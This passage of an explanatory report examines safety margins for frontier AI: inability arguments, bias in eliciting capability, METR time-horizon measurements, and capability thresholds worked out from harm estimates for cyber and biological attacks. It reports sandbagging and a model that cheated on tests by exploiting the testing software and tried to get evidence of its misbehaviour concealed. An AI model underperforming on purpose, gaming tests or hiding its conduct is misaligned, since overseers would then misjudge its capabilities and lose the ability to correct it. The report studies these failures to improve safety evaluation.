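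| Non-experts with the AI system | 24% | 15% |
| The AI system alone, with tools and fine-tuning | 29% | 17% |
| Apprentices with a search engine | 50% | 40% |

The company estimates the danger threshold T as the apprentices' average. For Q, it uses the AI system's score when working alone, because this is higher than the non-experts' score and a non-expert could leave the system to work by itself. The margin is 50 − 29 = 21 points for finding vulnerabilities and 23 points for exploiting them.

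The company then estimates how much error the margins must cover. It tested 18 apprentices, whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so their average could be about 7 points too high (two standard errors). With 200 challenges, chance could make the AI system's score about 6 points too low. The company allows another 6 points for better scaffolding during the year. The total is 19 points, which is less than either margin, so the company concludes that the system can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level.

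Before release, an outside tester spends a week improving the scaffolding and raises the score for finding vulnerabilities from 29 to 35. The margin is now 15 points, which is less than the 19 points of allowances. The company can therefore no longer argue that the system is not capable enough to cause catastrophe, even though it remains well below the average apprentice. The allowance for a year's improvement also looks too small, since one tester used it up in a week.

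The choice of threshold is a further weakness. If the apprentices' scores follow a bell curve, about one apprentice in twelve would score below 29, and some of them may still be able to attack a water utility. A stricter company could set T at the score that 95 percent of apprentices exceed, which is about 25. The AI system scored above that in the first test. More tests of the AI system can't settle which threshold is right, because that depends on how much skill a real attack requires.

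### Measuring a margin with easier tasks

A pass-or-fail result on a dangerous task doesn't show how far a failing system is from succeeding. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose testing the system on easier versions of the task and on the task's components. In their example, the tasks get progressively harder, and the last is a real-world cyberattack that the AI system carries out on its own. The margin is the difference in difficulty between that attack and the hardest task the system can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also favors gradual scales over pass-or-fail tests, such as milestones within a long task.

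A developer might use these five tasks:

1. Explain a published vulnerability.
2. Exploit it in a practice system by following instructions.
3. Exploit it without instructions.
4. Find and exploit an unknown vulnerability in a practice network.
5. Do the same in a real, defended network.

A system that can do only the first two of the five steps has a margin of three steps. But the steps have no fixed size. On a bridge, 40 tons of margin is twice as much as 20 tons, whereas AI developers could take several years to cover three steps or cover them all with a single new model.

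Clymer and colleagues rate the argument's potential strength as "strong", meaning it could bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level on its own. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that they consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its capabilities are so far below the danger threshold that errors in measuring the gap hardly matter.

They rate the argument's scalability as "weak" because it would probably fail before AI systems could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy, measured by economic value. A system that capable could probably also do some dangerous things, such as earn enough money online to keep copies of itself running. Useful and dangerous abilities overlap. For example, a system that can find vulnerabilities for the people fixing a program can also find them for an attacker. Companies therefore use up their safety margins as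 they improve their products.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds. Testers become less sure that the tests reflect the dangerous ability, that the thresholds are in the right place, and that the system isn't *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging is a particular problem because more capable systems are more likely to be able to do it. The developer therefore needs a larger margin as the system becomes more capable, but the margin gets smaller. The institute considers the template a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but expects more capable systems to need additional arguments, such as ones about safeguards.

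### When failing an easy task proves little

Much of this reasoning assumes that a system which fails an easy task will also fail a harder one. This is usually true of people, since somebody who can't add fractions won't get far with calculus, but it is a poor assumption about computers. For example, a chess program can beat the world champion and be unable to play noughts and crosses.

Barnett and Thiergart's condition is that success at the proxy task must be *necessary* for success at the dangerous one. If there is any way to do the dangerous task without the ability that the proxy tests, failing the proxy proves little. For example, an AI system might fail to open a Mechanical Turk account because it handles web pages badly, yet be able to earn money by writing software, or by persuading a person to open the account for it.

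Component tasks can provide better evidence, but only if every route includes the component and nobody else can supply it. Suppose an attack has five steps and the AI system can do all of them except the third. If a non-expert can do the third step, or pay someone to do it, the system's failure offers no protection. The vulnerability-finding challenges have this weakness, because an attacker can use a vulnerability that somebody else has published. So the company in the example would be unwise to rely on a low score for finding vulnerabilities if the score for exploiting them were high.

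Barnett and Thiergart think testers could justify a proxy task for misuse by people if they understood the methods of attack as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify one for AI systems acting on their own, which might use methods unlike any human's.

Barnett and Thiergart raise a similar doubt about early-warning tests, in which developers often look for a *precursor*, an ability expected to appear before the dangerous one. They accept that this order is sometimes predictable. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can hide a sophisticated back door in a program. But they argue that nobody can rigorously show that a precursor has to come first, or say how much further training separates it from the dangerous ability. Both abilities might appear together if they have a common cause. A developer who tests for the precursor after each round of training could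 then find both in the same round.

Developers could use pairs of harmless tasks to check the assumption that a system that fails an easy task will also fail a harder one. They would give both tasks to many existing AI systems and count how many fail the easy task but pass the hard one. If 20 systems fail the easy task and none of them passes the hard one, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The rate could be even higher, because this calculation assumes that the systems are independent, and systems trained by a few companies on similar data are hardly independent. The check would still be worth doing, because a single exception would show developers that a system can pass the hard task without being able to pass the easy one.

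### How the doubts add up

Each of the six subclaims can be fairly convincing while the whole argument is weak. Suppose a developer is 95 percent sure of each one. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the separate doubts, 6 × 5 = 30 percent, so the developer can count on only 70 percent confidence in the conclusion.

That figure is a guaranteed minimum, no matter how the doubts are related. If they are independent, the chance that all six subclaims are true is 0.95⁶, or about 73.5 percent. If only one mistake could make any of them false, and it would make all six false, the chance is 95 percent. To guarantee 95 percent without knowing how the doubts are related, the developer must be about 99.2 percent sure of each subclaim.

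*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) did this calculation for a small part of the cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a novel attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. That allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. This part has seven components, counting the assumptions that connect the steps. To be 95 percent sure of the whole claim, the developer would need to be about 99.3 percent sure of each component, whether it adds the doubts or multiplies the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult for any of the claims. They list independence among the assumptions behind adding the doubts, but the minimum this gives for overall confidence holds without it.

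Bloomfield and Rushby developed the approach to safety cases that the two methods come from, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend either method for general use. Both methods give very low confidence at the top of a long argument, almost regardless of how the argument works. A careful developer who splits one vague claim into five precise ones may get a lower figure than a careless developer who leaves it vague. Subclaims also sometimes support a conclusion in different ways, in which case having more of them should increase confidence.

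This objection is sound where a developer has two different tests of the same ability, such as a study with human participants and a test of the AI system working alone. It does little to defend the inability argument, because strength in one of the six subclaims doesn't make up for failure in another. For example, excellent fine-tuning on other routes doesn't help if the red team has overlooked the easiest one.

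A 30 percent chance that the argument is flawed adds less than 30 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, because a system can be harmless even if the argument for its harmlessness is bad. Suppose that, if the argument is flawed, the system has a one in a hundred chance of causing a catastrophe while it is in use. The formula for model doubt then gives an added risk of 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.3 percent. That is three times the 0.1 percent that Clymer and colleagues mention as an example of an acceptable threshold.

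Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers appoint opponents, including people from outside the company, to look for flaws, much as a court hears a prosecutor as well as a defence lawyer. In one case they cite, an external review of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and have regulators require developers to publish and justify every assumption behind their tests, and halt development if the justification is inadequate.

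### What engineering margins rely on

Engineers can trust a margin partly because of facts about steel, uranium and rats that may not hold for AI systems.

They can measure the quantity and the threshold on the same scale, in tons or milligrams. AI developers can count solved challenges precisely, but the score doesn't measure danger. In the example, the AI system and an average apprentice are 21 points apart on a set of puzzles, but nobody knows how many more points the system would need before it could successfully attack a water utility.

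Engineers also test at the threshold or close to it. They load steel until it breaks, and criticality analysts check their programs' results against experiments with assemblies that were critical. AI developers mostly can't do this. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that they can observe whether an AI system helps with a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen, but not whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with it. Cyberattacks are easier to study because a practice network can closely resemble a real one.

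A stable threshold is even harder to find. The critical value of k is always 1, and even a corroding bridge loses strength slowly enough for inspectors to measure it. The capability at which an AI system becomes dangerous depends on who uses it, what other tools they have and how good the defences are, and all of these change. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that a general-purpose model can't cause harm by itself, since somebody must have the intention and the resources to use it. They criticise frontier AI safety cases for examining capability apart from any particular setting, whereas a traditional safety case covers a specific use in a specific environment.

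A developer could reply that a claim about every realistic setting is stricter than a claim about one setting. This is a good reply for a very weak system, which is harmless everywhere. For a system near the danger threshold, the developer has to specify which attackers and defences the threshold assumes, and the argument no longer holds when those change.

Unlike steel, an AI system may also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately performs worse when it is being tested. Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the leading models of 2024 could do this, but a developer can't just assume the same of more capable models. The problem is less serious for misuse, because testers only have to draw out as much ability as an attacker could. If the danger is that the AI system will act on its own, Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers have to get close to the limit of what it can do.

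Finally, engineers can often control how an object is used after they approve it. A nuclear licence can fix the enrichment of the uranium and the shape of the tank. An AI developer has similar control only while it keeps the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, on its own computers. During that time it can retest or withdraw the system, although users will still build scaffolding that the testers never saw. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and train the model further, and the developer can't withdraw the model if the margin turns out to be too small.

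## Measuring an AI system's capability and how fast its margin shrinks

Most mistakes in testing an AI system make it look weaker than it is. Testers may make too few attempts, use the system badly, or finish before somebody finds a better way to use it. The system may also underperform on purpose. All of these make Q too low and the margin too large.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose an AI system fails a proxy task ten times out of ten. As with the ten rats that developed no tumours, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence, because (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ is about 0.05. After 60 failures in a row the upper bound is 4.9 percent, and after 300, about 1 percent.

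Whether 4.9 percent is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. At that rate a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success is 63 percent in 20 attempts and 95 percent in 60. So even if testers fail 60 times out of 60, they can't rule out that an attacker who also makes 60 attempts would very probably succeed. To be 95 percent confident that the attacker's chance is no more than 10 percent, testers need to make about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker will, and all of them must fail. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that means more than 2,800 failures in a row.

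Retrying is easier for some attackers than for others. Someone growing a pathogen uses up materials with each failure, and a failed attack on a live network may alert its owner. But an attacker who has a copy of the target software can practise in private as often as the budget allows.

These bounds also assume that the attempts are independent. Sixty attempts could mean sixty tasks tried once each, or six tasks tried ten times each. If the system always passes or always fails a given task, the repeats add no information, and failing all six tasks gives a bound as loose as 39 percent. Repeats help testers find rare successes on a single task, and a wider range of tasks shows whether the failures are typical.

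### Weak elicitation

If testers use the system badly every time, more attempts don't help, because the resulting error is a bias and doesn't average out. A system given a confusing prompt or the wrong tools may fail the thousandth attempt for the same reason it failed the first.

The UK AI Security Institute tested AI models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack. Raising the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the words or parts of words that models read and write) improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs money to do this, but no particular skill. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget would have underestimated what its model could do for anyone willing to pay ten times as much.

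Developers could estimate the bias roughly as criticality analysts do. For each older model, they would compare the score their testers reported before release with the best score anyone has since achieved with it on the same tasks. The average difference would be the bias, and the more the differences varied, the more further allowance developers would make. The estimate would probably still be too low, because people may yet find better ways to use those models.

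### Improvements after the test

Even perfect elicitation covers only the methods that exist on the day of the test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common scale for later improvements, called *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the computing power used in training to get the same benefit. Suppose a prompting method raises a model's score from 40 to 50, and reaching 50 without it would have required five times the computing power in training. The method's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

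Davidson and colleagues examined methods such as giving the model tools, prompting it to reason in steps and choosing the best of several answers. Most of the methods had a gain of more than 5 on at least one test, and some had a gain of more than 20. Those that involved fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

Those figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built some of the same methods into training, so adding them again would gain less. Recent figures often combine the effects of several causes. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.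 Newer models, better tools and researchers' growing experience could all have contributed. To set an allowance for one model, a developer has to hold that model fixed and vary only the tools and prompts.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the AI company has since rewritten, made this kind of allowance a rule. A model could keep its existing safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next trigger level. To show this, Anthropic had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach that level "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Its testers had to use versions of the model without safety training and consider what a realistic attacker could add, such as scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. They also had to allow for further improvement in the months after the test, in case someone stole the model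 or modified it through Anthropic's fine-tuning service.

Anthropic gave no figure for that allowance and admitted in a footnote that such effects were very hard to estimate. It did require a full new assessment if a model was at least four times ahead of the last fully assessed model in *effective compute*, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them.

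The two rules covered different improvements. A prompting method with a gain of 5 is worth more than the fourfold increase in effective compute that required a retest, but Anthropic defined effective compute by a model's performance without such methods. The method would therefore have counted only under the six-month rule, and people could have used it for most of the six months before the retest.

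The policy was stricter when evidence was missing, requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had passed the trigger level unless the company could show that the model was far enough from it. Anthropic expected there might be a substantial period in which testers could neither show that models were close to the level nor rule it out.

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5. It judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of human control. METR then assessed a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and found an improvement in line with the existing trend and no change in design or training that was critical to these risks. METR's allowance for further development was therefore sufficient in this case, but it would not have covered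 a successor with a new architecture.

### Deliberate underperformance

A low score can also be a sign of sandbagging. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks for this on GPT-5. Testers had an AI system review the reasoning GPT-5 wrote out as it worked, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to reveal whether the results were misleading. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically.

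The first check works only if the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. The more a model can do without writing anything down, the less there is to review. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, tested this ability and predicted that models might manage tasks that take a person 7 minutes by 2028, and would likely manage 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can probably already succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra passes nearly all the tasks in the test.

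METR (2026) found that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on tests and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to get evidence of its misbehaviour concealed. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and disclosed this, because the company would probably notice worse behaviour too. But METR warned that if later models misbehave much less, they may just have learned to avoid detection. Testers can't rule that out before release without deep access to the company's internal systems.

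A model that can hide some of its ability might be able to hide a great deal, so no fixed number of points can account for deliberate underperformance. A developer has to treat it as model doubt instead.

### Time horizons near the top of the test

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures capability by *time horizon*, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. METR gives each model many tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve to its success rate at different lengths, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. This measure is convenient for margin arguments because a model's capability and a possible danger threshold can both be expressed in hours.

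To find that crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it passes. By 2026 it was running out of hard enough tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. The new tasks and testing software raised the horizon of GPT-5 by 55 percent and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent, although the models hadn't changed. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. The correction had much less effect on older models, whose results depend less on the choice of analysis.

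*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The interval's upper bound is more than twelve times its lower bound, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using then.

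With GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depended on how METR counted cheating. In some tasks, the model exploited the testing software to learn about hidden tests, and in one it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
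| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

For an inability argument, the usual rule of scoring cheating as failure is the least cautious of the three. A model that cheated might have done the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't existed, and finding a flaw in the testing software is a skill that an attacker could use. But counting every instance of cheating as success exaggerates the model's ability, because a model that reads an answer hasn't shown that it can work it out. Leaving those attempts out avoids both mistakes but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

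METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This evidence is reasonable but weaker than a measured margin, since relying on the trend could miss a model that breaks with it, which a test ought to detect. OpenAI also had the right to approve METR's report, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

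Doublings of the horizon may also not be equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. He found that tasks hardly get harder for the models between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the easy stretch may overstate how fast horizons will grow beyond it. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost steadily with each doubling, which supports counting in doublings there, but the data become sparse in the range a developer would need.

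### Test tasks and real work

Some evidence suggests that test scores overstate what models can do in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, though METR had estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for a model from February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that models can complete real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after some adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate. Benchmark-based estimates at the same success rate are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

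A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months, so a developer might want to count those months as extra margin. Criticality analysts can't count it as extra margin when their program overestimates k, and the same caution makes sense here. Some failures at real work happen because a researcher gave vague instructions or asked for something impossible, and Naam tries to correct for these failures. An attacker can choose tasks that suit the model. The average also hides large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run its finished models. A developer that measures capability by real work also has to restate the danger threshold in the same terms, which may remove much of the extra margin.

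In November 2026, METR published new results from longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are relevant if the feared outcome requires good judgement about what to research next. They have little bearing on whether a model can break into a computer, because software can check whether an attack worked, and models have improved quickly at tasks that software can check.

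### A 32-step attack

Tests on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network show how fast a safety margin can shrink. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in an attack on the network. In April, the institute reported that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. A company that took Opus 4.6's result to mean it had six months to prepare safeguards would have had about two months.

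The average was a poor warning even in April. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, so a developer who used the average as Q would have calculated a remaining margin of 10 steps, even though the model could already finish. An attacker needs only one complete run. If the true rate of complete runs was 30 percent, a tester making only three attempts had a 34 percent chance of seeing none.

The simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. There may still be a margin between the model's capability and what such a break-in would require, but the test can't measure it because a model that completes all 32 steps already has the highest possible score.

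### Converting a margin into months

A company that plans its safeguards needs to know how long the margin will last. If time horizons double every d months, the time until a company's models reach the threshold is

months left = d × log₂(T/Q),

where the logarithm counts the doublings between Q and T. This is the time until a *new* model reaches T. A model already in use improves only through better tools and further training.

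With an invented threshold of 160 hours, about a month's work for one person, a model with a horizon of 12 hours is 3.7 doublings below the threshold (a ratio of 13.3). At one doubling every four months, it would reach the threshold in 15 months. If the threshold is really 40 hours, only 1.7 doublings remain, or 7 months. Dividing the threshold by four always removes two doublings from the margin, whatever its original size.

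Suppose also that better elicitation would have doubled the measured horizon. Subtracting one doubling leaves 11 months for the higher threshold and 3 months for the lower one. The table repeats the calculation for the two ends of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, with the figures after the allowance for elicitation in brackets:

| Horizon | Months to 160 hours | Months to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
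| 5.3 hours | 20 (16) | 12 (8) |
| 12 hours | 15 (11) | 7 (3) |
| 66 hours | 5 (1) | already passed |

The same test results could therefore mean that the model is 20 months short of the danger threshold or already past it. Reporting only the 15 months leaves out that range.

The doubling time is also uncertain. METR's January data gave 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At 89 days, the 15 months become 11 and the 7 become 5. Progress may also have accelerated since. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that its models' scores on a broad index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the four-month doubling time for time horizons shortened by the same factor, 15 months would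 become 8 and 7 would become less than 4. This calculation may count some of the acceleration twice, because the four-month figure could already include part of it. Outsiders can't easily check, since Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

A smooth trend also hides the jumps in capability that come when a company finishes a new model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and two and a half months later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12. That is about 1.3 doublings, whereas a four-month doubling time would predict 0.6. In January, Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March she considered this much too low. With a threshold of 40 hours and one doubling subtracted for elicitation, the 12-hour model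 has 0.7 doublings left, so another jump of 1.3 doublings would take the next model past the threshold.

The remaining time also starts running when the company has the model, which may be well before outsiders can test it. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. An estimate of the company's remaining time based on its public models would have used too low a Q and overstated the time left.

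## Estimating the capability level at which catastrophe becomes possible

The formula for the months left depends on the danger threshold, T, and the example used guesses of 160 hours and 40 hours for it. A company can't stage a catastrophe to find T, so it has to work T out from an estimate of harm.

### Working back from tolerable harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how to derive a capability threshold in three steps. First, someone decides how much risk is tolerable, stated as the likelihood of a given amount of harm. Analysts then build a risk model of how an AI system's capabilities could lead to that harm. Finally, they estimate the capability level at which the risk exceeds the tolerable amount. The first step is a value judgement, and the other two are factual estimates.

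Suppose a regulator will tolerate one additional successful attack on a water utility every 1,000 years. Its analysts expect people using the AI system to make five serious attempts a year, so the regulator can accept an increase in the chance of success of at most 0.001/5 = 0.0002 per attempt. They also estimate that a system scoring 40 on a set of hacking challenges raises the chance by 0.0001, and that each additional 5 points doubles that increase. The danger threshold is then a score of 45.

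A critic who accepts all the regulator's factual estimates but will tolerate only one attack every 10,000 years gets a threshold of about 28. Another critic accepts the regulator's tolerance but expects 20 attempts a year, and gets 35. If the regulator publishes only its threshold of 45, neither critic can tell whether they disagree with the regulator about values or facts.

Regulators in other fields set very different limits on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. That 100,000-fold range would move the threshold in the water example by 83 points. Part of the spread is reasonable, because some limits cover a whole country's transport of dangerous goods, while others cover only a single tunnel or installation and so should be lower.

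Someone also has to choose the baseline for measuring "additional" risk. If each company compares its new system with those its competitors already offer, every release may look harmless, but ten releases that each raise the existing risk by 10 percent multiply it by 2.6.

The paper recommends that risk estimates inform capability thresholds but not determine them, mainly because the estimates are unreliable. Companies also benefit from low estimates. One suggested remedy is to ask separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that none estimates the total. This wouldn't help much if they all erred in the same direction. If five assessors each understated the probability for their stage by 20 percent, multiplying their estimates would give about a third of the correct total.

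### Expected harm from cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries the derivation on cyberattacks with actual numbers. For each type of attack,

expected harm a year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. One example is ransomware against larger companies, in which attackers lock the victim's files and demand payment. The paper assumes that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, of which half would succeed and do $4 million of harm each, or $100 billion in total. It also assumes that public access to Claude Mythos Preview would lead to another 5,000 attempts a year, of which 60 percent would succeed. These extra attempts would add 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion of harm a year.

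The same calculation for ten types of attack gives these totals:

| Type of attack | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $26.4 billion |
| Email fraud, and ransomware against small firms | $23.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at larger companies | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended targets and infrastructure | $0.2 billion |
| Total | $67.9 billion |

The 60 percent estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. An earlier evaluation recorded 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts, and in a later one Claude Mythos Preview completed 6 in 10. The network had no defenders, so 60 percent is probably too high for real companies. The paper also multiplies the chances of getting through each phase of an attack, which gives a second estimate of 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the first. It does not resolve the difference between the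 two.

Another assumption, that the same AI system wouldn't make existing criminals any better at ransomware, makes the total too low. The $12 billion includes only the new attempts. If existing criminals' success rate also rose from 50 to 60 percent, ransomware against larger companies would add $32 billion.

All of the figures depend on an estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines surveys of victims with spending on security. The FBI recorded only $16.6 billion of reported losses in 2024, which the paper treats as a lower bound. The figures for the ten types of attack were chosen to add up to $500 billion, so they aren't ten separate pieces of evidence, and if the baseline is wrong by a factor of two, all the other figures are wrong by the same factor.

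The paper then multiplies the harm by an *exposure multiplier*, which depends on how people can access the model. Public access through the company's own servers counts as 1. Publishing the weights counts as 2, because anyone can then remove the safety training and build the model into attack tools. Safety filters lower the multiplier to between 0.45 and 0.6. If the company serves only vetted customers, the multiplier is 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who rarely pass the checks, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

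With vetted access, the added harm falls to $0.32 billion a year, below the paper's $1 billion benchmark. But the paper's multipliers are guesses, and nobody has measured them. If vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as the paper assumes, it would exceed the benchmark.

The benchmark is also open to dispute. It comes from a California law that counts damage from a single incident, but the paper applies it to a yearly total, nearly three quarters of which comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. People might tolerate a billion dollars of scattered fraud from a widely useful product but not a single billion-dollar attack on a power grid. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and treats the benchmark as a rough reference. The paper also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders, although $18 billion would remain even if those benefits cancelled the first two rows of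 the table.

### Varying the baseline

These numbers don't yield a usable capability threshold. Under the paper's assumptions, even a model that never completes the simulated attack adds $49.9 billion a year in harm if the public can use it. The added harm must therefore reach $1 billion at a lower capability level, one too low for the simulated attack to measure.

Suppose instead that a regulator counts only ransomware and data theft at larger companies, and tolerates $1 billion of added harm a year. With public access, a model that completes the simulated attack in a share *p* of its attempts adds $30 billion × *p*. The danger threshold is then *p* = 1/30, or 3.3 percent. The table shows how it changes with the baseline and with access:

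| Access | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 8.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Public access | 16.7% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Public access with filters | 30% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Vetted customers | none | none | none |

"None" means that the added harm stays below $1 billion even if every attempt succeeds. In each of the other rows, uncertainty about the baseline alone changes the threshold by a factor of ten. With the FBI's figure as the baseline, the threshold for public access would be about 100 percent.

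A short test can't reliably show whether a model has reached a threshold this low. A model with a true completion rate of 3.3 percent would fail ten attempts in a row 71 percent of the time.

The paper proposes requiring extra safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. This trigger isn't based on the dollar figures. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the paper treats the first completions as a real change in what AI systems can do. That is a sensible reason to examine a model more closely, but it doesn't show how much harm the model could cause.

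The trigger also has a technical flaw: one lucky attempt can set it off. The paper tries to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval it specifies, a single success meets that requirement. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.3 to 45 percent. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 or 2 percent would fix this but would miss some models that can complete the attack occasionally.

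### Why the paper gives no figure for biology

For biological attacks, analysts would have to fill in the same formula with almost no data. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare that the number of attempts a year is close to zero. Nobody has observed a success rate, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Analysts can check an estimate of ransomware losses against the next year's losses, but they have no such data for checking an estimate of the harm from biological attacks.

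*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found no published set of expert estimates that covers AI's help at every stage of an attack and is supported across companies. It also found no test comparable to the simulated network. Such a test would have to cover the whole process, be hard enough that models haven't mastered it, and have been checked by outsiders.

The paper explains that AI help would matter most at the stages where an attacker is least likely to succeed. An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If an attacker already has a 90 percent chance of getting through the planning, even perfect help with planning raises the overall chance by only 11 percent. At a stage that requires laboratory skill, where the attacker's chance might be 1 percent, help could raise the overall chance as much as a hundredfold.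 Existing tests, however, mostly measure knowledge and planning.

Some stages have alternative routes, so their difficulty gives less protection. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 27 percent. Laboratory automation could also let software do some tasks that now require manual skill. A threshold based on today's difficult stages would then be too high.

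### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps with hands-on laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

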